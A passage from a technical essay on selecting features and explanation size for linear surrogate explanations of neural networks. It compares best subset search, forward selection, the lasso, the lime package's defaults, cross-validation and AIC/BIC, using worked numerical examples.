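Exact methods avoid checking every combination by ruling out many at once, a technique called branch and bound. Suppose an analyst wants the best two features of the example network and has already found that 4z₁ + 2z₂ has an MSE of 2.26. Six of the ten possible pairs leave out z₁. Even an explanation using all four other features would have an MSE of 17, so none of these six pairs can do better than 2.26. Three of the remaining four pairs leave out z₂. Using every feature except z₂ gives an MSE of 5, which rules out those three. The analyst has proved that z₁ and z₂ are the best pair with two more calculations,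 instead of checking the other nine pairs.

Forward selection is a faster shortcut. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the error most. Choosing 8 features out of 100 this way takes 100 + 99 + … + 93 = 772 regressions. But forward selection never removes a feature it has added. An even faster shortcut is to fit one regression with all the features and keep the k with the largest weights.

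Both shortcuts find the best explanation of every size for the example network, but they can differ when features are correlated. Suppose another network's output is a + b + c, where each letter tracks a different word and is +1 if that word is present and −1 if it is absent. All eight combinations are equally likely. The analyst adds a fourth candidate feature, m, which is +1 if at least two of the three words are present and −1 otherwise. The table gives the R² of the set each method finds.

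| Size | Best subset | Forward selection | Largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 (m) | 0.750 (m) | 0.333 (a) |
| 2 | 0.778 (m, a) | 0.778 (m, a) | 0.667 (a, b) |
| 3 | 1.000 (a, b, c) | 0.833 (m, a, b) | 1.000 (a, b, c) |

Forward selection starts with m, the best single feature, and never removes it, so it misses a perfect explanation at size 3. Ranking features by their weight in the regression with all four fails at size 1. The three words already determine the output, so m gets a weight of zero and is ranked last, even though it is the best single feature.

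Repairing such mistakes often takes little computation. *Fast Best Subset Selection* (2018) combines a quick initial search with a second search that looks for local improvements. In this case, replacing m with c would turn forward selection's three features into the perfect explanation.

### The lasso and refitting

The lasso doesn't search through sets of features directly. It minimizes

½ × MSE + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|)

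where λ is the penalty. The analyst starts with a penalty so high that every weight is zero and gradually lowers it, and features enter the explanation along the way. This sequence of explanations is the lasso path.

In the example network, each weight can again be chosen separately. If a feature's coefficient in the network is c, the lasso picks the w that minimizes ½(c − w)² + λ|w|. For a positive c, this w is c − λ if c is larger than λ, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.75, the coefficients 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 become weights of 3.25, 1.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. The penalty has selected the three features with the largest coefficients, which are the best three to keep.

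But it has also made all three weights too small by 0.75. That adds 3 × 0.75² = 1.69 to the error, so the MSE is 2.95 and R² is 0.868. If the analyst refits the three features' weights by plain least squares, they return to 4, 2 and 1, and R² rises to 0.943.

Without refitting, the lasso makes small explanations look worse than they are because it shrinks their weights. Its three-feature explanation has a lower R² than the two-feature explanation 4z₁ + 2z₂, which has 0.898. The lasso reaches an R² of 0.943 only when the penalty falls to 0.25, where its explanation has four features. An analyst who compares sizes using the shrunken weights would conclude that explaining the network's output takes more features than it does.

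LIME's K-Lasso avoids this problem by refitting. For K = 3, any penalty from 0.5 up to but not including 1 selects z₁, z₂ and z₃, so the refitted explanation is the same. Ribeiro and colleagues used K-Lasso because they considered the exact problem intractable.

But refitting can't correct a poor choice of features. In the case with the words a, b and c, the lasso selects only m for any penalty between 0.5 and 1.5. Just below 0.5, it adds all three words at once, and m stays selected until the penalty reaches zero. The number of features therefore jumps from one to four, and no positive penalty gives the perfect explanation with three. *Robust subset selection* (2020) points out that the lasso's penalty doesn't directly control the number of features.

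A penalty's value also can't be interpreted without the formula. Hastie and colleagues write the lasso with the sum of squared residuals instead of half their mean. For the 32 inputs of the example network, a penalty of 0.75 in the formula above is equivalent to a penalty of 48 in theirs.

### The dispute over best subset and the lasso

Statisticians disagree about whether the lasso is only a faster substitute for best subset selection. Bertsimas and colleagues argued that best subset selection is better and that modern optimization software had made it practical. They found provably best explanations within minutes for problems with hundreds of features. Their software also keeps a lower bound on the error, so a user who stops it early knows how far from the best the current answer could be.

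They object to the lasso mainly because it shrinks weights. When features are correlated and the data are noisy, a low penalty lets in many irrelevant features with small weights, while a penalty high enough to remove them can remove relevant features too. Best subset selection gives a feature its full weight as soon as it enters, which leaves less for correlated features to explain. In their simulations, best subset selection gave sparser models that also predicted better.

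Hastie and colleagues repeated the simulations with a wider range of noise and got a different result. They measured noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of the output divided by the variance of the random part. The original simulations used ratios of roughly 2 to 10, while the new ones ranged from 0.05 to 6. The lasso predicted better when the ratio was low, and best subset selection generally did better when it was high. With 500 data points and 100 features, for example, the two methods predicted equally well at a ratio of about 0.42.

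Forward selection did about as well as best subset selection throughout. It had done poorly in the original study because Bertsimas and colleagues chose its size by AIC but tuned the other methods on separate validation data.

The overall winner was a version of the relaxed lasso, which mixes the lasso's weights with the refitted ones:

relaxed weight = γ × lasso weight + (1 − γ) × refitted weight

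A γ of 1 gives the ordinary lasso, and a γ of 0 gives full refitting. For the example network, a penalty of 0.75 and a γ of 0.5 give weights of 3.625, 1.625 and 0.625 and an R² of 0.924. In the simulations, γ was chosen using validation data, so the method could shrink the weights when the data were noisy and refit them otherwise. The ordinary lasso tended to use many more features than the other methods, because it shrank the weights in its smaller models too much for them to predict well.

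Hastie and colleagues thought high signal-to-noise ratios were unrealistic. At a ratio of 6, a perfect model could explain 6/7, or 86%, of the variance, which they called unheard of in noisy observational data. They considered a figure of 20% to be more typical.

If a neural network always returns the same output for the same input, the only error in a linear explanation of it comes from nonlinearity. In the example network, the linear part has a variance of 21.26 and the product has a variance of 1, so the equivalent of the signal-to-noise ratio is about 21. For the two language models that Lauziere and colleagues studied, adjusted R² values of 0.72 and 0.76 correspond to ratios of about 2.6 and 3.2. All three ratios are in the range where best subset selection usually did better.

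Nonlinearity differs from noise, though. If the analyst queries all 32 inputs of the example network, the product is exactly uncorrelated with every feature, so least squares recovers the weights perfectly. Shrinkage can then only make the fit worse, because there is no random error to reduce. If the analyst queries 20 inputs at random, the product will usually be correlated with some features by chance, which distorts the weights much as noise would, but the analyst can fix this by running more queries.

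So for most linear explanations, it makes sense to refit the weights and treat the lasso as a shortcut for finding features. The exception is when there are many features and the analyst can make only a few queries. In Hastie and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 features and only 50 or 100 data points, best subset selection had little or no advantage over the lasso, even at high signal-to-noise ratios. They limited the software to three minutes per size, which may have held it back. Noise is also present if the analyst has to estimate a language model's probabilities by sampling its answers.

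### Exact search in 2025 and 2026

Slowness used to be a good reason to avoid best subset selection. In Hastie and colleagues' simulations with 100 features, it took about two hours to go through 50 sizes, and the software proved its answer was the best for only about 18 of them. Forward selection took 0.8 seconds and the lasso took 0.009 seconds.

Newer methods have made exact search much faster, mainly by speeding up the calculation of the bounds that rule out combinations. *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (Liu, Shafiee and Lodi, 2025) replaced a slow part of this calculation with a step that takes about as long as sorting the features. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) extended the approach to every branch of the search and ran it on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many similar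 calculations at once.

The next improvement was to process many branches at once. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, tested this on a dataset with 4,735 features. Their program took 52 seconds to find the best set of 10 features and prove it was the best. An earlier GPU program that handled one branch at a time took 65 minutes, and Gurobi, a leading commercial optimizer, had not finished after three hours. The new program can also list the sets of features that fit almost as well as the best one.

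Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026), in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*, solved problems with 100,000 features and 10,000 data points in an average of 257 seconds, stopping when the answer was provably within 1% of the best possible score. Their score penalizes each feature used instead of capping the number, and both groups add a small penalty on squared weights, so "best" refers to these slightly different objectives.

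Their experiments also suggest that exact search should suit neural networks well, because the search runs faster when there is less noise. With 30,000 features, the program took 57 seconds at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 and 217 seconds at a ratio of 1, and it didn't finish within four hours at 0.5. Smaller explanations are also faster to find. The search took 19 seconds when the data depended on 5 features and about 25 minutes when they depended on 20.

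These tests used ordinary regression data, but the optimization problem is the same when the outputs come from a network. An analyst can include nearness weights by multiplying each query's output and features (and the constant for the intercept) by the square root of its weight. For a text of a few hundred words and an explanation that uses at most ten of them, there is no longer much reason to assume the exact problem is intractable. Forward selection is still useful for producing thousands of explanations quickly.

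### What the lime software does

People who use LIME through its software may not get the procedure in the paper. The Python package lime has five settings for choosing features:

| Setting | Rule |
|---|---|
| forward_selection | Add one feature at a time |
| highest_weights | Fit all the features and keep the largest |
| lasso_path | Choose features with the lasso |
| none | Use all the features and ignore the limit |
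| auto | Use forward_selection for a limit of up to 6 features, and highest_weights above that |

The default setting is auto. For data in tables, the default limit is 10 features, so unless the user changes these defaults, the package ranks features by weight and never runs the lasso. For images, the default limit is 100,000, which in practice keeps every patch.

Under the automatic rule, raising the limit from 6 to 7 features also changes the method, so the seven-feature explanation may not contain all the features in the six-feature one. An analyst who plots fit against size with this setting could see fit jump, or even fall, at seven features because of the change in method rather than anything in the network.

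The Python version of highest_weights multiplies each absolute weight by the feature's value in the input, so a feature with a value of zero ranks last however large its weight is. The R version of lime ranks by the absolute weight alone. The two rules give the same ranking for explanations of text, where every word in the original has a value of 1.

After choosing the features, the Python package fits the final weights with ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, while the paper used ordinary least squares. The difference is usually tiny. With 5,000 equally weighted queries and a penalty equal to the sum of squared weights, the weights in the example network would shrink by about 1 part in 5,000. The difference becomes serious only when the nearness weights are so small that the penalty affects the fit more than the data does, as in the image explanations that Tan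 and colleagues examined. To follow the paper's procedure, a user must select lasso_path and supply an ordinary least-squares regression for the final fit.

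## What does cross-validated error choose?

After finding the best explanation of each size, the analyst still has to choose a size. Adding a feature never raises the squared error on the queries used for fitting, so choosing by that error always leads to the largest explanation. An extra feature can raise the error on new queries, because its weight is an estimate and partly reflects chance. Cross-validation estimates the error on new queries by splitting the data into parts and testing on each part after fitting on the others.

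### Folds and leave-one-out

K-fold cross-validation splits the queries into K groups called folds, often 10. For linear explanations, the steps are:

1. Set one fold aside.
2. On the remaining queries, find the best set of features of each size and fit its weights.
3. Predict the network's outputs for the fold set aside and record the squared errors for each size.
4. Repeat for every fold and average the errors for each size.
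5. Take the size with the lowest average and fit an explanation of that size to all the queries.

The chosen features can differ from fold to fold, so the average scores a size and a search method rather than one list of features. Comparing sizes also keeps the number of candidates small. A text with 100 different words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of words but only 101 sizes, counting zero. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, warn against using cross-validation directly when the number of candidates grows exponentially with the amount of data. Their remedy is to pick the best-fitting candidate within each group and then cross-validate between groups, as described above.

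Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every query its own fold. With m queries this seems to need m regressions, but for least squares one is enough. Define the leverage hᵢ of query i as the amount by which its own prediction rises when its output rises by 1. Let gᵢ be the prediction for query i from the full regression, and g₋ᵢ the prediction from a regression fitted without query i. If the network's output had been exactly g₋ᵢ, adding query i to the data would have changed nothing. The output was really fᵢ, so adding the query moves the prediction by hᵢ(fᵢ − g₋ᵢ). That gives gᵢ = g₋ᵢ + hᵢ(fᵢ − g₋ᵢ), or after rearranging,

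fᵢ − g₋ᵢ = (fᵢ − gᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

The leave-one-out error is the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage. The leverages add up to the number of fitted weights, including the intercept.

Suppose an analyst has queried each of the example network's 32 inputs once. By symmetry, every input has the same leverage, which is (k + 1)/32 for an explanation with k features. The five-feature explanation has a residual of +1 or −1 on every input and a leverage of 6/32, so each leave-one-out error has magnitude 1/(1 − 6/32) = 1.23, and its square is 1.51.

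| Size | MSE on the 32 inputs | Leave-one-out MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.26 | 7.12 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.51 |

Leave-one-out selects four features, which is wrong here because the five-feature explanation has lower error across all 32 possible inputs. Leave-one-out scores regressions fitted to only 31 inputs, which have slightly inaccurate weights and which nobody will use. An analyst who has queried every input, as Lauziere and colleagues had with their 8,192 prompts, can calculate the error directly.

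### What has to stay inside the folds

The shortcut assumes a fixed set of features. If the analyst used the outputs to choose the features, they have to repeat the search inside each fold, as in step 2.

With 100 queries and 1,000 candidate words that have no effect on the output, the word most correlated with the output will have a correlation of about 0.33 by chance, so a regression on it explains about 11% of the variance. If the analyst picks this word using all the queries and only then runs leave-one-out cross-validation, the estimated error is about 9% lower than with no words. The error on new queries would be about 11% higher than with no words. The estimate is too low because each left-out query was already used to pick the word.

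The same problem affects the estimated error of the chosen size, since the lowest of several estimates tends to be too low. Arlot and Celisse advise testing the whole procedure, including the choice of size. This means running a second cross-validation around the first. Mervyn Stone called this a "double cross" in 1974.

Near-duplicate queries cause a different leak. A global explanation of a spam classifier might be fitted to 100 emails and 20 slightly edited versions of each. A random split puts versions of the same email in both the training and held-out data. A surname that occurs in only one email can then look like a good predictor, because it identifies that email's other versions. To measure how well the explanation does on new emails, an analyst should keep all versions of an email in one fold. Independent random queries often coincide when there are only five words. Those duplicates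 are harmless, because new queries would coincide with the old ones just as often.

### How many queries the fifth feature needs

Under standard assumptions, Arlot and Celisse split the expected error of a fitted regression into the error of the best possible weights and the extra error from estimating them. Each fitted weight adds about σ²/m, where σ² is the noise variance. With random queries to the example network, the missing product z₁z₂ acts as noise with variance 1, so each weight adds about 1/m.

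The fifth feature lowers the error by 0.01. It pays for itself when 1/m is below 0.01, which means above roughly 100 queries.

| Queries | Expected error, size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.361 | 1.111 | 1.120 |
| 100 | 1.310 | 1.061 | 1.060 |
| 1,000 | 1.265 | 1.015 | 1.006 |
| 10,000 | 1.261 | 1.011 | 1.001 |

The fourth feature lowers the error by 0.25 and is already worth including with 20 queries. With uncorrelated ±1 features, a feature reduces the error on new queries if its weight is larger than about σ/√m. For the example network, this threshold is 0.1 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000. So the size that cross-validation selects depends on how many queries the analyst ran, which is unrelated to how many features a reader can use.

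Using few folds slightly favours smaller explanations, because each regression is fitted to less data. With five folds and 100 queries, each regression uses 80, so estimating the fifth feature's coefficient adds 1/80 to the error. Including that feature lowers the total error only when there are more than about 125 queries in all. Ten folds are usually enough. In one comparison that Arlot and Celisse describe, the chance of selecting the true model hardly changed between 10 folds and leave-one-out.

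### Fresh queries as test data

Cross-validation was designed for data that are hard to get, but an analyst explaining a network can usually test on fresh queries. This is simpler because the analyst fits each candidate once, on all the original queries, and the test measures the error of that exact explanation. If the analyst uses the fresh sample to pick a size, another fresh sample gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen explanation's error.

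The test sample may have to be much larger than the fitting sample. With exact weights, the four-feature explanation has a squared error of 1.01 + 0.2z₁z₂z₅, while the five-feature explanation always has a squared error of 1. The difference averages 0.01 but varies by 0.2 either way, so its standard error on n test queries is 0.2/√n. The average difference equals two standard errors only at 1,600 test queries. The fifth feature is just worth including with 100 fitting queries, but a test sample of that size is too small to show this reliably.

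Fresh queries are hard to justify when each one takes a lot of computation, as with a large language model reading a long document. In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assume a fixed limit on tokens (the word pieces that a language model processes), which limits the number of queries. One of their examples is a 6,000-word contract. They gave ordinary LIME 1,000 queries per document, which is too few to determine thousands of separate weights. Removing the 100 words that LIME ranked highest did not change the probability of the model's answer, on either contracts or scientific papers, with either GPT-4o or DeepSeek V3.

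Their method first uses a small, cheap model to narrow the document to the parts that matter, for instance by paragraph and then by sentence. It then queries the expensive model, varying only the words in those parts. Removing the top 100 words now lowered GPT-4o's probability by 0.75 on the contracts. Narrowing the document without the cheap model gave a similar drop, 0.76.

Dividing the work this way also makes cross-validation easier. The narrowing uses none of the expensive model's outputs, so the analyst can do it once, outside the folds, without causing the leak in the 1,000-word example. Cross-validation can then use every query to the expensive model for both fitting and testing the regression. The resulting error applies only to versions of the document in which everything outside the narrowed selection stays intact.

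Liu and colleagues also report that narrowing improved explanations of ordinary film reviews by 11.4% on average. But they compared the full review with the best of many narrowed versions. If they chose that version by the same score, some of the gain would appear even if narrowing did nothing.

### The one-standard-error rule

Many analysts choose the simplest model whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest, rather than the model with the lowest error. *Balance model complexity and cross-validated score*, a guide from the Python package scikit-learn, describes this rule. The standard error is the standard deviation of the K fold errors divided by √K. Analysts prefer the simpler model because a difference this small could easily be chance.

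Carnegie Mellon University lecture slides apply the rule to a lasso on simulated data, where it raised the penalty from 3.458 to 6.305 and reduced the number of features from 19 to 16. The model that generated the data had 10 features.

The rule's allowance for simpler models comes entirely from uncertainty about the errors, which shrinks with more queries. The standard error usually falls in proportion to 1/√m, while the gap between two explanations' errors settles at a fixed value. In the example network the standard error falls even faster, because the squared errors of the five-feature explanation are all close to 1. At 200 queries the standard error is roughly 0.025 and the expected gap between sizes 4 and 5 is 0.005, so the rule typically selects four features. At 10,000 queries the standard error is about 0.0005 and the gap is 0.01, so the rule selects all five, even though the network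 and the reader are the same.

The rule is a sensible protection against chance when queries are scarce. It isn't a way to decide how much fit to give up for a shorter explanation, although analysts who like short models sometimes use it that way.

### Predicting well and finding the right features

Cross-validation can also add features that have no effect. *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion* (Stone, 1977) showed that with enough data, leave-one-out cross-validation chooses the same model as AIC, a score with a fixed penalty for each fitted parameter. The result covers models fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by the logarithm of the probability density they assign to each left-out value. Its key assumption, that the model is true, fails for a linear explanation of a nonlinear network, though Stone noted that weaker assumptions suffice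 in particular cases.

For least squares, the penalty on each extra weight follows from the leverage formula. When h is small, 1/(1 − h)² is about 1 + 2h. Leverages average (k + 1)/m, so each extra weight adds about 2/m of the MSE to the leave-one-out error.

Stone also considered the case where two models are both true and one has superfluous parameters. With one superfluous parameter, leave-one-out picks the larger model when a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 2, which has a probability of 16%. This probability doesn't fall as the data grow. If the example network had 20 more words that it ignored, leave-one-out on a large random sample would add about three of them on average. Their weights would be only around 0.02 with 10,000 queries, so they would do almost no harm to the predictions, but they would make the explanation three lines longer.

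Jun Shao proved the general result in 1993. If the true model is linear and among the candidates, then as the data grow, leave-one-out almost always includes every feature that matters, but the chance that it includes too many doesn't go to zero. To fix this, the share of the data used for testing has to approach 100%, while the number of queries used for fitting still grows without limit. Fitting on fewer queries makes unnecessary weights increase the prediction error more, and testing on more makes that increase easier to detect.

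Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, found that how well a selection method works depends on whether any candidate is exactly correct. AIC and similar methods tend to pick a candidate that is too large when several are correct, but do nearly as well as the best candidate when none is. Explanations of neural networks are usually closer to the second case, although Shao's theorems assume random noise in the outputs. In the example network, no linear explanation is exact, every feature has some effect, and choosing all five features is right if the goal is prediction.

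Rivals and Personnaz (1999) concluded in *On Cross-Validation for Model Selection* that cross-validation selects linear models very poorly compared with classical significance tests. A test at the 5% level admits an irrelevant feature 5% of the time, whereas cross-validation admits one 16% of the time. But the test doesn't keep explanations small for long either, because more queries make smaller weights significant. The fifth feature's weight of 0.1 has a standard error of about 1/√m after m queries, so it typically becomes significant at around 400 queries.

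The conflict is sharper with the lasso. In *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) considered normally distributed variables that are all independent except for one correlated pair. The correct model for predicting one member of the pair uses only the other. As the sample size grows, and the number of variables grows with it (no faster than some power of the sample size), the penalty that predicts best selects the wrong set with probability approaching 1, and many of the selected variables are unrelated to the target.

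The cause is the same shrinkage that made the lasso use too many features in Hastie and colleagues' simulations. A penalty large enough to keep the noise out shrinks the one useful weight too much. Cross-validation selects the penalty that predicts best, so it chooses a smaller one that lets noise in. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that a larger penalty can find the correct set under certain conditions. Refitting the weights before measuring the held-out error, as K-Lasso's procedure allows, removes most of the reason to choose too small a penalty.

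### A very large case: datamodels

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fitted tens of thousands of lassos, with penalties tuned for prediction, to predict how a neural network would classify a given image based on which examples it was trained on. Each feature records whether one training image is included. Each query trains a new network from scratch on a random subset of the training images and records its margin on the target image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. The regression therefore explains a training procedure rather than a single network.

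CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave the lasso 50,000 features. The researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, at 17 seconds each on one graphics processor, and another 150,000 on halves of a set of satellite images. They could reuse the same networks for every target image, so they fit a separate lasso for each of the 10,000 test photographs and 50,000 training photographs. They mention cross-validation as a way to set the penalty, but in the experiments they chose the penalty for each test image using one fixed validation set of trained networks. With so many networks, there was little need to rotate the folds.

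Tuning the penalty mattered a great deal. Without a penalty, a regression on 300,000 networks predicted outputs for new subsets less accurately than a regression on 10,000 networks with the best penalty. Part of the reason is noise, since training twice on the same images gives different networks.

On new random subsets, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset. Part of that correlation would come from the intercepts alone, because the figure pools all the test images and some are easier than others whatever the training set. A harder test removed 10 to 1,280 training images picked for their likely influence on the target. The predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96 for the photographs and 0.90 for the satellite images. For about half of a sample of 300 test photographs, the regressions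 identified 250 or fewer training images whose removal would make networks misclassify the photograph.

These results are good for prediction, which the penalty was tuned for. They don't make the non-zero weights a reliable list of the training images that matter, for the reason Meinshausen and Bühlmann gave. Ilyas and colleagues mostly looked at the largest weights, which tended to belong to images that resembled the target. ContextCite later used a similar design for language models, with a document's sentences in place of training images, so a query takes one run of the model instead of a whole training run.

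## What do AIC and BIC choose when the network's output has no noise?

Cross-validation estimates the error on new queries by holding some queries back. AIC (the Akaike information criterion) and BIC (the Bayesian information criterion) use every query for fitting and add a charge for each weight instead. For an explanation with k features, fitted by least squares to n queries, the scores are

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

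BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

RSS is the residual sum of squares, so RSS/n is the MSE on the queries used for fitting. The analyst scores the best explanation of each size and keeps the one with the lowest score. With eight or more queries, ln n is above 2, so BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does. The intercept and the noise variance are also fitted, but they add the same amount to every candidate's score.

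Both formulas assume that each output is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise from a normal distribution with constant variance. A network that always returns the same output for the same input has no such noise.

### Where the charges come from

*Information criteria for model selection* (Zhang, Yang and Ding, 2023) derives both scores from the likelihood, the probability density that a fitted model gives to the observed outputs. If the noise is normally distributed, −2 times the log of the highest likelihood is n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant, which explains the first term of each score.

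AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new outputs. If the analyst knew the right weights, the squared residuals would sum to about nσ², where σ² is the noise variance. Fitting k weights lowers this sum by about kσ² on the data used for fitting, because the weights partly fit the noise. On new outputs, the resulting errors in the weights raise the sum by about kσ². The two sums therefore differ by about 2kσ², or 2k after dividing by σ².

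Mallows's Cp applies this correction directly to the squared error. It is RSS + 2kσ̂², up to scaling and a constant, where σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance, usually taken from the regression on all the features. Cp and AIC lead to the same choice in large samples.

BIC approximates the evidence for a model, which is the likelihood averaged over all the weights that seemed possible before seeing the data. As n grows, the range of values that fit well shrinks in proportion to about 1/√n for each weight. The evidence is therefore roughly the highest likelihood times (1/√n)ᵏ, and −2 times the log of the second factor is k ln n. If every candidate was equally probable beforehand, the one with the lowest BIC is approximately the most probable afterwards.

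Zhang and colleagues also derive BIC from description length. Data from n queries determine a weight to a precision of about 1/√n, so writing it down takes about ½ log₂ n bits. That is 2.5 bits with 32 queries and 6.6 bits with 10,000. The data support the extra digits, whether or not a reader needs them.

### The fifth feature again

The table gives the scores for the example network, using the residual variances over all 32 inputs. In the columns for n = 32, each possible input counts once. In the columns for n = 5,000, the analyst has drawn inputs at random, so each appears about 156 times.

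| Size | RSS/n | AIC, n = 32 | BIC, n = 32 | AIC, n = 5,000 | BIC, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.26 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 9,173 | 9,179 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 30.1 | 33.0 | 4,081 | 4,094 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 13.4 | 17.8 | 1,162 | 1,181 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 58 | 84 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 17.3 | 10 | 43 |

Both criteria choose four features with 32 queries and five with 5,000. The fifth feature raises R² by only 0.0004 regardless of the number of queries, n, but it lowers the first term of each criterion by n ln(1.01/1.00), or about 0.00995n. This reduction exceeds AIC's added penalty of 2 when n is above about 200, and BIC's added penalty of ln n when n is above about 650.

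These thresholds are averages, because the estimated weight on z₅ varies from sample to sample. AIC includes z₅ about half the time at 200 queries, and BIC at 650. At 5,000 queries, both almost always include it.

BIC's larger penalty is useful when some features have no effect at all. If the network ignores 20 words, AIC, like leave-one-out, would add about three of them. With 10,000 queries, BIC would have about a 0.2% chance of adding each one, so it would usually add none.

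### Small samples and many candidates

AIC's penalty is too small when the number of parameters is not small compared with n. The corrected version, AICc, adds 2d(d + 1)/(n − d − 1), where d counts every fitted parameter, including the intercept and variance. For the 32 inputs, this raises the penalty for the fifth feature from 2 to 3.3. With 5,000 queries, the correction is negligible.

AIC and BIC can also favor adding a useless word when the analyst searches through many candidates. In the earlier case of 100 queries and 1,000 irrelevant words, adding the best word lowers the first term by about 11.5 but raises the penalty by only 2 under AIC and 4.6 under BIC, so both scores fall.

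Extended BIC adds 2γ ln C(p, k) to BIC, where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from p candidates and γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, the penalty for the first word chosen from the 1,000 is 4.6 + 13.8 = 18.4, which is enough to exclude it. The risk inflation criterion instead uses a penalty of 2 ln p per feature, which is 13.8 here and also enough to exclude the word.

When p is small, extended BIC's added penalty can favor using more features. With five features, there are five ways to choose four but only one way to choose all five, so the added penalty is smaller for all five. For the 32 inputs and γ = 1, extended BIC is 17.40 for four features and 17.33 for five. This changes the choice from four features to five, even though the penalty is meant to prevent overfitting. Zhang and colleagues point out that the added penalty falls once k exceeds p/2, and suggest replacing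 it with one that never falls, such as γk ln(1 + p/k).

### Yang's result

BIC's main strength is consistency, which means that if one of the candidates is exactly true, the probability of choosing the smallest true candidate approaches 1 as the data grow. AIC's main strength is minimax-rate optimality, which means that its worst-case prediction error, over all the weights the true model might have, shrinks as fast as any method's can. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no consistent selection rule achieves this rate. Averaging the candidates, weighted by their Bayesian probabilities, doesn't achieve it either.

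A rule that adds a penalty of λ per feature shows why. Such a rule is sure to exclude useless features in the long run only if λ grows without limit as the number of queries, n, increases. But the rule tends to drop a useful feature whose weight is a little below √(λσ²/n). Dropping that feature adds almost λσ²/n to the error, while keeping it would add only about σ²/n. Under BIC, λ = ln n, so dropping the feature adds about 9 times as much error as keeping it when n is 10,000, and about 14 times as much when n is a million.

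Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, argue that this worst case is too artificial to matter. It requires the weight to shrink at the same rate as the threshold as the data grow, while staying just below it. Weights that shrink at that rate but stay slightly above the threshold are selected with probability approaching 1.

Their argument is persuasive for any one weight of a fixed network, since the weight doesn't shrink with more queries. BIC tends to miss z₅ below 650 queries and include it above that. But a text classifier may respond to hundreds of words with weights of all sizes, and then some weights will probably be near the threshold at any sample size.

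Other methods also combine the strengths of AIC and BIC. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) uses the data to decide which of the two suits the problem, so that predictions are close to the best available whether or not a candidate is exactly true. Zhang and colleagues describe the bridge criterion, which has a penalty of n^(2/3) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) and never selects more features than AIC. If only features count as parameters, the bridge criterion selects z₅ when there are more than about 8,100 queries.

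Zhang and colleagues think the common rule that AIC is for prediction and BIC is for explanation is too simple, because the better criterion for either purpose depends on the sample size and on how close the candidates are to the truth. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* (Findley, 1991) gives pairs of regression models, none of them exactly true, for which BIC almost certainly picks the smaller model in large samples although the larger one predicts better. Also, "explanation" in this rule means identifying the variables that generated the data, which a list of 200 words could do perfectly and still be too long to read.

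### Misfit in place of noise

The network's noise variance is zero. If an analyst uses that value in Cp, the penalty for additional features disappears and the score is just RSS, which is lowest with all five features at any sample size.

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, give a formula that leads to the same conclusion. Cp and AIC traditionally estimate the error on new outputs at the same inputs. The average amount by which the fitting error understates this error is

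(2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

where yᵢ is an output, ŷᵢ is its fitted value, and the covariance comes from drawing new noise. Querying a deterministic network again at the same inputs gives the same outputs. Every covariance is zero, and the MSE on those inputs needs no correction.

AIC and BIC still penalize features when the output has no noise, because they estimate the noise variance from the misfit. In the example network, they treat the error from the missing product z₁z₂ as random, although it is fixed and repeatable.

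Suppose the analyst runs all 32 inputs once and then duplicates the table of results, which adds no information about the network. RSS/n stays the same, but n doubles. With seven copies of the table in total, AIC switches from four features to five, and with 21 copies BIC does too.

Random sampling makes the same kind of copies. It takes about 130 random queries on average to see all 32 inputs, and later queries only repeat outputs the analyst already has. The same happens with larger examples. The seven-word YouTube comment has 128 versions, so 5,000 queries would sample each version about 39 times on average.

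Statisticians who work with computer simulations handle outputs without noise differently. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) describes how to build fast predictors for programs that are slow to run and always return the same output for the same input. It treats the unknown function as one draw from a random process. The outputs for untried inputs are then uncertain, and running the same input twice adds no information.

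Treating misfit as noise also makes a feature's value depend on what else the explanation includes. Adding 0.5z₄ to 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ lowers the residual variance from 1.26 to 1.01 and the first term of both scores by 0.22 per query. If the explanation already contains z₁z₂, the same addition lowers the residual variance from 0.26 to 0.01 and the first term by 3.26 per query, about 15 times as much, even though R² rises by 0.011 in both cases.

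The prompt experiment by Lauziere and colleagues, which covered every possible prompt, shows how generous the criteria can be in practice. For Mistral, moving from 17 terms to 126 lowers the first term by about 5,200, against a total extra charge of 218 for AIC and 982 for BIC. AIC would also accept 200 terms for GPT-OSS, where adjusted R² rose by only 0.04. (The published figures are too rounded to tell what BIC would choose there.)

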